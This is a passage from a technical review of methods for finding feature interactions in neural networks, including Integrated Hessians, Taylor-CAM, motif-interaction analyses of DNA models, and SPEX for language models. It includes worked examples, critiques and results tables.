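The diagonal entries Γ_ii have an extra term with the first derivative. Each row of the table adds up to the feature's Integrated Gradients score, and the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Janizek and colleagues call *interaction completeness*. In the XOR network with both features on, the two diagonal entries are 5.48 and the two entries for the pair are −5.48. All four add up to 0, which matches f(x) − f(x′) because the output is the same as at the baseline.

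For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1,1,1), the cross derivative at each point of the path is αβ, so Γ₁₂ is the double integral of (αβ)², which is 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. The diagonal entries are also 1/9, and the nine entries add up to 1.

The path therefore mixes contexts in which x₃ takes every value from 0 to 1. The cross derivative at each point has weight −t·ln t, where t = αβ is the fraction of the input that has faded in. This weight is zero at the baseline and at the complete input, and highest at t ≈ 0.37, so an interaction that exists only very close to the complete input contributes little.

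Blending hides the role of x₃. Compare the product with the function

g = 4/9 · (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − 1/9 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

In g, the effect of x₁ and x₂ is 4/9 for every value of x₃. But at (1,1,1), g and the product have the same table, with 1/9 in all nine entries. So the table alone does not show whether a pair's effect depends entirely on its context or not at all.

The diagonal can also receive part of the output when no feature has any effect alone. It receives a third of the output in the product and half in x₁·x₂. This makes it easy to misread Γ_ii, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as the main effect of feature i after subtracting its interactions.

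On the other hand, the path can find interactions that ArchDetect's two contexts miss. In the "take it easy" example, the pair interacted only when "easy" was present and "don't" was absent. The corresponding smooth function is x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄), and its Γ₁₂ is 1/9 − 1/16, or about 0.05. This value is nonzero because "don't" is only partly present along most of the path.

### Networks made of straight pieces

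Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which is max(0, z). Its graph consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the bend, where it doesn't exist. A Hessian of such a network would show no interactions at all. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU in the trained network with the smooth function SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

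The network needs no further training. A larger β makes this follow ReLU more closely, but a smaller β makes the integral easier to estimate. For a one-layer network, they prove that the number of points needed on the path grows at most in proportion to β². In practice, they usually needed fewer than 300 points, and often about 50.

Smoothing spreads each bend over a short stretch, so the cross derivative depends on how close an input is to a bend. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and x₁·x₂ are both forms of AND and have the same four masked outputs. At (1,1), the cross derivative is 1 for the product but about 0.0005 for the smoothed ReLU version with β = 10. Integrated Hessians gives much closer values, 0.25 for the product and about 0.17 for the ReLU version. The remaining difference comes from partly faded inputs, which masking never uses.

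### Does it find the right pairs?

Janizek and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 10 features. The target was a weighted sum of terms for 20 of the 45 possible pairs, all of the same form, such as x_i·x_j or max(x_i, x_j). They trained a network, ranked the pairs with each method, and replaced the top-ranked terms in the target with noise one at a time, retraining the network after each replacement. A better ranking should make the error rise faster.

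Integrated Hessians did better than ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection, contextual decomposition and the plain Hessian on all five forms of interaction. It did about as well as sampled versions of the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley Taylor index, but was much faster. For 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, the Shapley interaction index would take an estimated 1,000 hours with only 200 samples.

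The target in these data is a sum of pair terms, so no pair's effect depends on a third feature. The test therefore shows that the method can rank pairs, but not how well it works when a pair's effect depends on other features.

Janizek and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, and a simpler convolutional network to classify film reviews. DistilBERT rated "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The simpler network rated the same sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

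They also lengthened a sentence step by step, from "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". DistilBERT's confidence that the review was negative rose only from 99.81% to 99.84%, but the interactions between the adjectives became more positive with each added word. This is a simple way to display context, since the same pair appears in longer and longer sentences. It works here because the sentences remain natural, whereas deleting words from a real review often leaves nonsense.

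Some results made less sense, such as a positive interaction between "this" and "english" in one review. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the training data may be unrepresentative, or that the model has learnt interactions among more than two words that a table of pairs can't explain.

### Relations between parts of an image

A single pixel means little, so Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, take derivatives with respect to image regions. A convolutional network turns each region into a list of numbers. Grad-CAM, the attribution method on which they build, multiplies these numbers by the gradients of the output to estimate each region's importance. Their extension, Taylor-CAM, measures how much the importance of one region changes when another region changes. If x_ip is the p-th number for region i, the score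 in the version that worked best is

S(i,j) = [ Σ over p and m of x_ip · ∂²f/∂x_ip∂x_jm ]²

The score for inputs i and j can differ from the score for j and i, so the two scores are added. In one example, a driving system stops at a yield sign because a car is passing. Replacing the car with an empty road changes how the sign affects the decision.

The Taylor-CAM paper tested the method on pictures of six coloured shapes, with a network that answered questions such as "Which shape is closest to the pink square?" For each type of question, it took 20 correctly answered pictures and checked whether the top-ranked pair matched the object in the question and the object in the answer. It compared Taylor-CAM with GLIDER, an earlier method based on cross derivatives, and with Grad-CAM, using Grad-CAM's two most important regions as the pair.

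| Question | Taylor-CAM | Grad-CAM | GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest shape | 90% | 35% | 60% |
| Furthest shape | 55% | 50% | 35% |
| Number with the same shape | 60% | 40% | 45% |

The advantage is clear only for the first question. For the second, Taylor-CAM was right about one more picture than Grad-CAM.

A pair is also an incomplete answer to these questions. Whether the green circle is the closest shape to the pink square depends on where the other four shapes are, so those shapes are the pair's context. Taylor-CAM computes its derivatives with all the shapes present but draws boxes around only the pair. For the function x₁·x₂·x₃, with one number per region, the term for regions 1 and 2 is (x₁·x₃)². Its value depends on x₃, but the value alone doesn't show that region 3 is involved.

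Lerman and colleagues also acknowledge that Taylor-CAM may miss the relation that the network used. For example, if the furthest and second-furthest shapes are both blue, changing the furthest one doesn't alter the answer to a question about its colour.

### Uncertainty, and effects that vary across the data

All these scores come from one trained network, and another network trained on the same data might give different ones. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2019) estimates this uncertainty using a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Drawing the weights repeatedly produces many slightly different networks, and the spread of their cross derivatives gives an interval for each interaction.

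Cui and colleagues want one number per pair for a whole dataset, so they have to combine cross derivatives from many data points. As with masked contexts, effects of opposite sign can cancel. If f = x₁·x₂·x₃ and x₃ is 1 in half of the data and −1 in the other half, the average cross derivative of x₁ and x₂ is 0, while the average of its absolute value is 1. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation, but it also keeps positive and negative noise from cancelling.

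Their compromise, the Group Expected Hessian, sorts the data into clusters of similar inputs. It averages the cross derivatives within each cluster, then averages the absolute values of those results across clusters. To check for false alarms, they shuffled the target values of three datasets 500 times, which destroys all real interactions. With 95% intervals, about 5% of pairs should appear to interact by chance.

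| Dataset | Absolute value of the average | Grouped | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bike sharing | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21.0% |
| Energy efficiency | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

The grouped measure is close to 5% in two datasets and about 10% in the third. It is somewhat awkward to test because it is an average of absolute values and can't be negative. Checking whether an interval around it includes 0 therefore works only if the uncertainty is large enough.

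Grouping is sometimes worth the extra false alarms. In the bike data, the plain average missed the strongest interaction, which was between the hour and whether it was a working day, with a score of 0.337 and an interval from 0.253 to 0.421.

The clusters could also show context. If the cross derivative of a pair is positive in one cluster and negative in another, the features that distinguish the clusters may be the context that affects the interaction. Cui and colleagues point out that one can inspect each cluster separately, but leave this to future work. Their clusters reflect overall similarity between inputs, so they may not separate the data by the relevant feature. In the example with x₃, if each cluster contained equal numbers of inputs with x₃ = 1 and x₃ = −1, the average cross derivative in each cluster would again be 0.

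### From pairs to sets of pixels

The most recent of these methods, *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026), uses the Hessian to find groups of pixels that influence an image classifier together. It builds these groups by joining many pairs.

H-Sets first divides the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model. Within a region, it starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score and computes the cross derivatives of this pixel with all others. It then builds a set by adding the pixels whose cross derivatives are above a threshold of 0.5, strongest first. If the set is still too small, the strongest partner becomes the next starting point. A set can contain up to 2,000 features for ImageNet photographs and 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The procedure repeats until there are five sets. Mehrotra and colleagues also replace ReLU with a smooth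 function other than SoftPlus, which they found gave noisy interactions.

The rule for building sets has two weaknesses. It keeps only cross derivatives above 0.5, so it ignores negative interactions, including those between redundant pixels. It also compares new pixels with the current starting pixel but not with each other, so it can join features that don't interact as a group, as ArchDetect's merging step can.

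The scores of the finished sets also include effects other than interaction. H-Sets takes a random sample of each set's subsets. For each subset, it measures how steeply the output changes when all the pixels in the subset change together, and averages the absolute slope along the path from the baseline. It then combines the results into a score for the set. Mehrotra and colleagues describe this as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but the formula lacks the alternating signs that remove the contributions of smaller groups. Even a plain sum x₁ + x₂, in which the inputs don't interact, would therefore give the set {1,2} a positive score.

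They evaluated the heat maps on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. A higher number means a larger fall, and so a better map. The last column shows results for H-Sets with randomly chosen starting pixels.

| Images and network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | H-Sets, random start |
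|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
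| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

H-Sets had the best score in every row, often by a small margin. But with random starting pixels, it fell below MoXI in every row, and below plain Integrated Gradients in three of the four rows for CUB. So much of its advantage comes from the ordinary attribution method that picks the starting pixels. Changing the threshold for cross derivatives from 0.1 to 0.8 made little difference, with scores between 0.37 and 0.41 for MobileNetV3 on ImageNet. One could test what the Hessian contributes by starting from the same pixels and filling the sets with their nearest neighbours instead.

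Mehrotra and colleagues also report that the H-Sets maps are sparse, meaning they concentrate importance in few pixels. This sparsity depends largely on the maximum set size, which the user chooses. Raising the maximum from 250 to 5,000 features lowered the sparsity score from 0.99 to 0.85.

A finished set might contain both a pair and the pixels that make it interact, but the map doesn't show which are which. The cross derivatives used to make the map are all calculated from the complete image, so they can't show whether the pair would still interact if part of the image were missing.

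### Could a third derivative show the context?

The third derivative ∂³f/∂x_i∂x_j∂x_k measures how the cross derivative of i and j changes when feature k changes slightly. It is 1 for x₁·x₂·x₃ and 0 for the function g, so it distinguishes the two functions, which Integrated Hessians does not. Once a program has computed the cross derivative of a pair, one more backward pass through the network gives its derivative with respect to all other features, so a context map for a chosen pair would take very little computation.

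Lerman and colleagues have used third and higher derivatives for a different purpose, which is to find interacting groups of up to five features in tabular data. To limit computation, their method, T-NID, extends only the ten strongest interactions of each order. On ten functions with known interactions, its average score for ranking triples was 0.76, against 0.08 for Neural Interaction Detection, where 0.5 is chance. They scored only the groups that either method had proposed, so these numbers compare the two methods but don't show how many triples both missed. They also note that one can differentiate Taylor-CAM again to score three regions, but their image examples show pairs.

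A third derivative at the real input may also be misleading. An example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), another form of the three-way AND, smoothed with β = 10. The table shows how the interaction between inputs 1 and 2 changes as x₃ increases, with the cross derivative evaluated at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| x₃ | Cross derivative | Masked pair effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.86 |

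Feature 3 strengthens the interaction under masking but reduces the cross derivative almost to zero, because (1,1,0) lies exactly on the bend of the ReLU and (1,1,1) lies well past it. A map of third derivatives at the real input would therefore give feature 3 a small negative value, opposite in sign to its effect under masking.

Averaging along a path should help here too. Janizek and colleagues mention that one could measure larger groups by applying Integrated Gradients to itself more than twice, but they don't try it. A third application would give each of the 27 entries for x₁·x₂·x₃ the value 1/27. For g, the entry for features 1, 2 and 3 would be 0.

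### Plotting a pair against a third feature

Researchers can also avoid third derivatives by measuring one pair's interaction across many inputs and plotting it against another feature. Janizek and colleagues did this using 12,362 tests of two-drug combinations of cancer drugs on cells from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Their network predicted the response from the drugs, their molecular targets and the activity of 1,077 groups of genes.

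The drug Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its benefit varied. Integrated Hessians showed a negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, meaning the network predicted less benefit from combining the drugs than the sum of their separate effects. Janizek and colleagues plotted this interaction against the activity of a group of cancer-related genes and found that it tended to be more negative in patients whose genes in this group were more active.

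They could check these differences unusually well because they had test results for each drug alone, which the network had never received. From these, they calculated whether the two drugs had really reinforced each other in a given sample. The interaction scores were higher in samples where the drugs had done so (p = 0.00023). This supports the claim that the scores vary between patients roughly as the real interaction does, which a ranking of pairs could not establish.

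However, the check doesn't confirm the role of the cancer genes. Patients in whom these genes are active also differ in other ways, and among 1,077 groups of genes, some would show a clear trend by chance. A more direct test would be to change the activity of the cancer genes in the network's input for a single patient, keep every other feature fixed, and recompute the interaction between the two drugs.

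## What have models of DNA sequence shown about the context of a pair?

DNA is a string of chemical units called bases, which come in four types: A, C, G and T. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help control how active genes are. Each tends to bind to a short pattern of bases, called its *motif*, and may bind more strongly when another factor's motif is nearby. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict from the bases alone where these proteins bind or how active a gene is, then searched the networks for interactions between motifs.

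DNA is well suited to the study of context. A motif is a natural input feature, like a word in a sentence, and an experimenter can remove it by replacing it with random bases. The surrounding sequence is just as easy to replace, and the result is still a string of DNA, though perhaps unlike any in the training data. Biologists can also make some of the same changes in living cells and measure the effects, which provides a check independent of the network.

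### Mutating one base at a time

Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, look for interactions by changing one feature and recording how the importance of all the others changes. Their method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, starts with an attribution score C for every base. It then mutates a feature i, computes all the scores again and subtracts:

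score of j given i = C(j) in the original sequence − C(j) after the mutation of i

If C(j) were the fall in output from masking j, this score would be [v(N) − v(N∖{j})] − [v(N∖{i}) − v(N∖{i,j})], the pair effect with all other inputs present. In practice, C comes from gradients or from DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the network's internal values with those for a reference, such as shuffled versions of the sequence. This makes the score an approximation, so the score of j given i can differ from the score of i given j. The exact pair effect is the same in both directions, so any difference comes from the approximation, though Greenside and colleagues present it as a contrast with symmetric methods.

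The method is fast because one backward pass through the network scores every base at once. A sequence of 1,000 bases has 3,000 possible single mutations, so a complete map takes 3,001 sets of scores. Testing every pair of mutations directly would take about 4.5 million runs.

Greenside and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 random sequences of 200 bases. A sequence counted as positive only if it contained motifs for both ELF1 and SIX5, two transcription factors, and some sequences also contained irrelevant motifs. The network classified new sequences perfectly, and only ELF1–SIX5 pairs had high interaction scores.

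The method found the right pair, but it gave significant scores to the vast majority of ELF1–SIX5 pairs, which is odd given their context. Positive sequences contained one or two copies of each motif. When there are two copies of ELF1, removing one doesn't change the correct answer, so under the true rule neither copy interacts with SIX5 while the other is present. If one and two copies were equally common, eight of every nine ELF1–SIX5 pairs were in sequences with a spare copy of one or both motifs. Either the network's raw score kept rising with each extra copy, or the attribution scores did not reflect that the copies were spare.

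On real data, the method found interactions between the motifs of GATA1 and TAL1, two factors that bind together in blood cells. The interactions were strongest when the motifs were less than 20 bases apart, but some were strong at about 70 bases.

The results appear either as rows of letters or as a heat map. The letters are in three rows, and their heights show each base's importance before the mutation, its importance after, and the difference between the two. The heat map has the mutated features as rows and the responding features as columns. The most informative heat map is for Cbf1, a yeast factor that binds to the core sequence CACGTG. Le, Shimko and colleagues had measured its binding to more than a million sequences with this core and five varying bases on each side, and trained a network on the measurements. Greenside and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the scores over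 the 5,000 sequences that Cbf1 binds most strongly. A T just before the core interacted strongly with an A just after it. In the 5,000 sequences that Cbf1 binds most weakly, all interactions were weak.

Whether two of these bases interact therefore seems to depend on the other eight, although the heat map doesn't show which of the eight matter. The T–A interaction agrees with an earlier analysis by Le, Shimko and colleagues, but they had analysed the same network, so this isn't independent confirmation. Their measurements could provide it, because they cover nearly all of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, and one could use them to compute a pair's effect in almost every context without a network.

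A single map, like the table from Integrated Hessians, doesn't show whether a pair's effect depends on a third feature. To find out, one would have to mutate that feature and recompute the map.

*ReFeaFi* uses a similar display for promoters, the stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins. Its "pair dependency map" shows the pair effect for every two positions, again with all other bases in place, averaged over many sequences. The paper also sorts the maps into ten groups, which could reveal pairs whose effect changes with their surroundings.

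### Planting motifs in random sequences

The opposite approach is to discard the real surroundings. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, plant a pattern φ at a fixed position in many random sequences x₁, …, x_N and average the change in the network's output f:

importance of φ = (1/N) · Σ over n of [ f(xₙ with φ) − f(xₙ) ]

To measure an interaction, one plants each of two motifs alone and then both together in the same backgrounds.

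Koo and colleagues applied this to RNA, the copy that cells make of a gene, in which the letter U replaces T. Their network predicts how strongly a protein binds to an RNA sequence of about 40 bases. For the protein RBFOX1, they inserted one, two and three copies of its motif, UGCAUG, into 1,000 random sequences. Each added copy raised the predicted binding by roughly the same amount, so the copies hardly interacted. Two copies very close together had less effect, presumably because the two proteins obstruct each other. *TSPTFBS 2.0* applies the same procedure to plant DNA, inserting each motif at five positions in 1,000 sequences that the motif's transcription factor doesn't bind.

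Random backgrounds contain few motifs. With equal base frequencies, a given six-base motif occurs by chance in fewer than 1% of random 41-base sequences. If two motifs interact only when a particular third motif is present, their average interaction across random backgrounds will therefore be close to zero. Planting motifs in random sequences measures a pair in a nearly empty context, while Deep Feature Interaction Maps measure it in the full context. ArchDetect uses the same two extremes.

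Koo and colleagues plot the results for individual backgrounds as box plots, which show how much the effect varies. A wide box suggests that the background matters, but doesn't show which part of it matters.

RNA can fold back on itself, so that two stretches with matching bases pair up as a stem and the bases between them form a loop. The protein VTS1 prefers its motif in a loop. To test whether the network had learned this preference, Koo and colleagues also made random background sequences in which positions 6–16 always matched positions 23–33, and planted the motif in either the loop or the stem. The network predicted stronger binding in the loop, although it had received only the bases and no information about folding.

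This kind of context would be very hard to see on a context map, because any base can appear at a given position in the stem if its partner matches. The experimenters found it because they already suspected that folding mattered and built sequences to test this.

The results held for seven types of background, including shuffled sequences and real sequences with different levels of measured binding. Koo and colleagues point out that their dataset was unusually diverse by design, so the choice of background may matter more with other datasets.

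### Varying the distance between two motifs

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) measured how pairs of motifs interact in random and real DNA sequences. Their network, BPNet, takes 1,000 bases of DNA and predicts how strongly four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind at each position in mouse embryonic stem cells. They trained it on 147,974 regions of the genome.

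In the first test, the researchers planted motif A in random sequences and recorded the height h_A of the predicted binding peak for its factor. They then added motif B at a distance d, measured the peak again, and subtracted the signal that B produced there by itself to get h_AB. The interaction is the ratio h_AB/h_A, which is 1 if B makes no difference. In the second test, they replaced B with random bases in real sequences that contained both motifs.

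The display plots this ratio against distance, with one curve for each pair and direction. A Sox2 motif less than 35 bases away greatly increased the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif did not increase the binding of Sox2. This one-way effect is compatible with the symmetry of the pair effect because the two directions concern different outputs, the binding of Nanog and the binding of Sox2. The composite motif for Oct4 and Sox2 increased the binding of other factors at distances of up to about 150 bases. Oct4 and Sox2 can open up tightly packed DNA, which would explain the long range.

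The curves for Nanog also rose and fell about every 10.5 bases, which is one turn of the DNA helix, so Nanog seems to bind best when its partner's motif is on the same side of the helix. The distances between motifs in the genome and the measured binding of Nanog showed the same period. A heat map that summarised each pair with one number would not show this pattern. The simpler display in the paper doesn't show it either, because it averages the effect over distances below 35 bases and over distances from 70 to 150 bases.

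Effects in real sequences had the same direction and depended on distance in a similar way, but were smaller. Avsec and colleagues suggest that motifs in the genome are often weaker than the ideal versions they planted, or that other motifs nearby compensate for the loss of one. Only the second explanation concerns context. Planting the weaker, natural versions in random sequences would help distinguish between the two explanations.

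Cell type is also part of the context, since the same motifs can act differently where different factors are available. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) tested 138 pairs of motifs with separate networks for 189 human cell types. For each cell type, it averaged each pair's effect over 100 background sequences and five trained models. Masking the input of a network trained on one cell type can't reveal differences between cell types.

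### Replacing the surroundings of a gene

A gene's activity can depend on DNA tens of thousands of bases away, including *enhancers*, which raise it, and *silencers*, which lower it. *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics* (Toneyan and Koo, 2023) applies CREME, a set of tests for interactions at this scale, to Enformer. Enformer takes about 400,000 bases as input and predicts the results of 5,313 experiments, including measurements of gene activity. The published version, *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (Toneyan and Koo, 2024), also uses CREME to locate the important parts within an enhancer or silencer.

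Toneyan and Koo studied 4,527 genes active in a line of human blood cells. For each gene, they kept the 5,000 bases around its starting point and shuffled the rest of the sequence, preserving how often each pair of neighbouring bases occurred. They averaged the results of ten shuffles per gene. Predicted activity usually fell, but sometimes stayed the same or rose. They chose 152 genes whose surroundings clearly raised activity, 11 whose surroundings lowered it and 40 whose surroundings made little difference.

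They then moved each starting point, with its 5,000 bases, into the surroundings of other genes. Genes from neutral surroundings mostly stayed active wherever they were placed. Genes from enhancing surroundings lost half their activity on average when moved to another gene's enhancing surroundings, and more when moved to other kinds of surroundings. Silencing surroundings were largely interchangeable. Box plots show the results for each combination of gene and surroundings, making this one of the few displays that let the reader compare whole contexts instead of single features.

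To find out which parts of the surroundings matter, Toneyan and Koo divided them into tiles of 5,000 bases. In the first test, they shuffled a single tile of the real sequence. In the second, they kept only that tile and the gene's starting point and shuffled everything else. If there is hardly any activity without the starting point, the first test measures the pair effect of the tile and the starting point in the full context, and the second measures it in the empty context. The results often differed. Many tiles had little effect by themselves, and tiles from neutral or silencing surroundings had more effect when taken out of those surroundings. So the interaction between a gene's starting point and an enhancer depends on other elements.

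The next test shuffled tiles one after another, each time choosing the tile whose loss reduced activity most. In enhancing surroundings, about five tiles accounted for more than 80% of the activity. Toneyan and Koo plotted the remaining activity against the number of shuffled tiles, with a second curve for what would happen if the separate effects of the tiles simply added up. Averaged over all 152 genes, the curves were close together. But the average combined three patterns:

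- In 65 genes, the effects were roughly additive.
- In 59, the tiles were redundant, so shuffling one had little effect while others remained.
- In 28, they were cooperative, so losing any one of several tiles removed much of the activity.

Redundant tiles have a negative pair effect and cooperative tiles have a positive one. These effects largely cancelled out in the average, which hid interactions in more than half of the genes.

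Enhancers can be redundant without any special relationship between them. When Toneyan and Koo added more and more enhancers to shuffled DNA, the predicted activity levelled off. If activity depends on the total strength of all enhancers and has a ceiling, any two strong enhancers will look redundant once the total is near that ceiling. The relevant context is then the combined strength of the other enhancers, regardless of which ones they are. A map that highlighted individual tiles would be misleading for such a gene.

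At a smaller scale, *Explainable AI–Guided Virtual Experiments Reveal How DNA Sequence Context Shapes Gene Regulation* (2025) placed the same arrangements of motifs in different background sequences. The background sometimes accounted for most of the predicted activity, especially for housekeeping genes, which nearly all cells need. Some of that background may be weak binding sites that searches for clear motifs miss. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (2026) argues that such sites are widely important because transcription factors help each other bind.

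### What agreement with the laboratory supports

Avsec and colleagues made the most direct check of a predicted pair. In one region of mouse DNA that contained a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif, they used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other. For each mutation, they grew three separate groups of cells and measured the binding of both factors. As BPNet had predicted, mutating the Sox2 motif greatly reduced Nanog binding, but mutating the Nanog motif did not change Sox2 binding.

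This is strong evidence that the one-way effect occurs in real cells, not just in the network. The experiments did not mutate both motifs together, so they did not measure all four outputs in the pair effect. That matters little here, because Nanog binding at its own motif disappears when that motif is mutated.

The experiment provides much less evidence about context. Suppose the region also contains a third motif, k, and compare two hypothetical networks. In one, the Sox2 motif always doubles Nanog binding, while in the other it does so only when k is present. The table shows the Nanog binding that each network would predict.

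| Version of the region | Sox2 motif always helps | Sox2 motif helps only with k |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Sox2 motif mutated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| k mutated | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both mutated | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The networks match on the first two rows, the versions that correspond to the experiment. A context map would highlight k for one network and not for the other, yet both networks would pass the check. Repeating the experiment in more cells would not help, because k would be present every time. Only an experiment that also mutates k could show which map is right.

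Natural genetic variants let researchers check interactions in many more sequence contexts. Greenside and colleagues used variants that change the binding of five transcription factors in human cells. For all five, these variants had stronger interaction scores with bases up to 15 positions away than control variants did, which shows that the scores help identify variants that affect binding. This doesn't confirm which bases the variants interact with, because no one mutated those bases too. An independent study of variants found that changes to GATA1 motifs can affect TAL1 binding up to 75 bases away, which supports the long-range interactions between those two factors.

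Some laboratory checks don't involve pairs. Koo and colleagues compared their network's scores for single-base changes to the RBFOX1 motif with separate measurements of binding strength, and the two agreed well (p = 0.0015). This supports the network's scores for one motif, but not its predictions about spacing or folding.

Success at short distances does not carry over to long ones, as *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters but mostly ignore distal enhancers* reports. Toneyan and Koo found that most of the enhancers Enformer relies on are close to the gene. This may partly be because the network failed to learn the effects of distant enhancers, so a blank area far from a gene on a CREME display is weak evidence that the DNA there has no effect in the cell.

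A network can also learn biases of the measuring technique. Koo and colleagues found that, in nearly all of their RNA datasets, a stretch of G and C near one end of the sequence changed the predicted binding. They don't know the cause, but many steps of the laboratory procedure could produce it. *ChromBPNet* (2025) deals with a similar problem in measurements that use an enzyme to cut accessible DNA. The enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, and without a correction this bias appears in the importance scores as if it were part of gene regulation. New measurements with the same enzyme would contain the same bias, so they would match the network's predictions even where its importance scores are wrong about the cell.

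## How are interactions between inputs found in large language models?

A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 word pairs, and each pair has 2⁹⁹⁸ contexts. Sampling 100 contexts for every pair would take about 200 million runs of the model. Even ArchDetect, which uses only two contexts per pair, would need about a million runs. Each run of a large language model takes a lot of computation, so a practical method has to find the interacting words without testing every pair.

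Another difficulty is that a language model outputs text, but calculating the pair effect requires a numerical output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the choice of this number as an open problem for language models, along with the choice of features and the amount of computation required. For question answering, researchers often let the model answer the complete prompt, then measure how probable that answer is when part of the prompt is masked. The masked output v(S) is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, the words or word fragments that the model produces one at a time. An interaction on this scale supports or opposes the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was right.

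### Recovering a short list of interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for groups of all sizes at once. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, writes the masked outputs as a sum of *Fourier coefficients* F(T), one for each group of features T:

v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N of (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T)

F(T) = 1/2ⁿ · Σ over S ⊆ N of (−1)^|S∩T| · v(S)

The sign of each term depends on whether the number of visible features in T is even or odd. Like Harsanyi dividends, Fourier coefficients are enough to recover every masked output of any function. But each Fourier coefficient is an average over all masked outputs, so small errors in individual outputs largely cancel. A dividend adds and subtracts a few outputs without averaging, so their errors can build up.

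Two quantities from the earlier sections are multiples of these coefficients. The average effect of the pair (i,j), weighting every context equally, is 4·F({i,j}). The contrast C(k) on that pair's contrast map is −8·F({i,j,k}).

SPEX assumes that only a few of the 2ⁿ coefficients are large. It finds them as follows:

1. Choose eight random sets of words and combine them in all 2⁸ = 256 ways. In each combination, a word is visible if it belongs to an odd number of the combined sets.
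2. Run the model on these 256 masked prompts and compute a small Fourier transform of the outputs. This sorts all the groups into 256 bins, and each bin's value is the sum of the coefficients of the groups in it. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
3. Repeat the runs with a chosen list of words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. A bin's value changes sign if its dominant group contains an odd number of the switched words. For example, if the group is {never, fails}, switching "never" alone reverses the sign, but switching both words does not.
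4. Work out the group from the sign changes for many such lists. The lists come from an error-correcting code of a kind that engineers use in digital communication, so SPEX can still identify a small group when a few of the signs are wrong.
5. Subtract the group's contribution from the other bins that contain it. This may leave another group alone in its bin, so the search continues until it finds no more.

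SPEX uses three independent sets of bins, because two groups that share a bin in one set will probably be in different bins in another. For 1,000 words, it needs 55 lists to identify groups of up to five words. With 256 bins per set, and including the unswitched runs, this takes 3 · 256 · 56 = 43,008 runs, about 4% of what ArchDetect would need. A version with 16 bins per set takes 2,688 runs but can separate fewer groups.

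### How well does the list predict the model?

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with three billion parameters. Each DROP question is about a paragraph, and the features are the words of that paragraph. HotpotQA questions require several Wikipedia articles to answer, and the features are sentences.

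Faithfulness measures how well the recovered list predicts the output for 10,000 new random masks. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. The table compares SPEX with Faith-Banzhaf, a regression that includes every pair, and with the better of two methods that score features one by one.

| Dataset | Features in the input | SPEX | All pairs | Single features |
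|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| | 256–511 words | 0.76 | not feasible | 0.62 |
| | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | not feasible | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | not feasible | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | not feasible | 0.53 |

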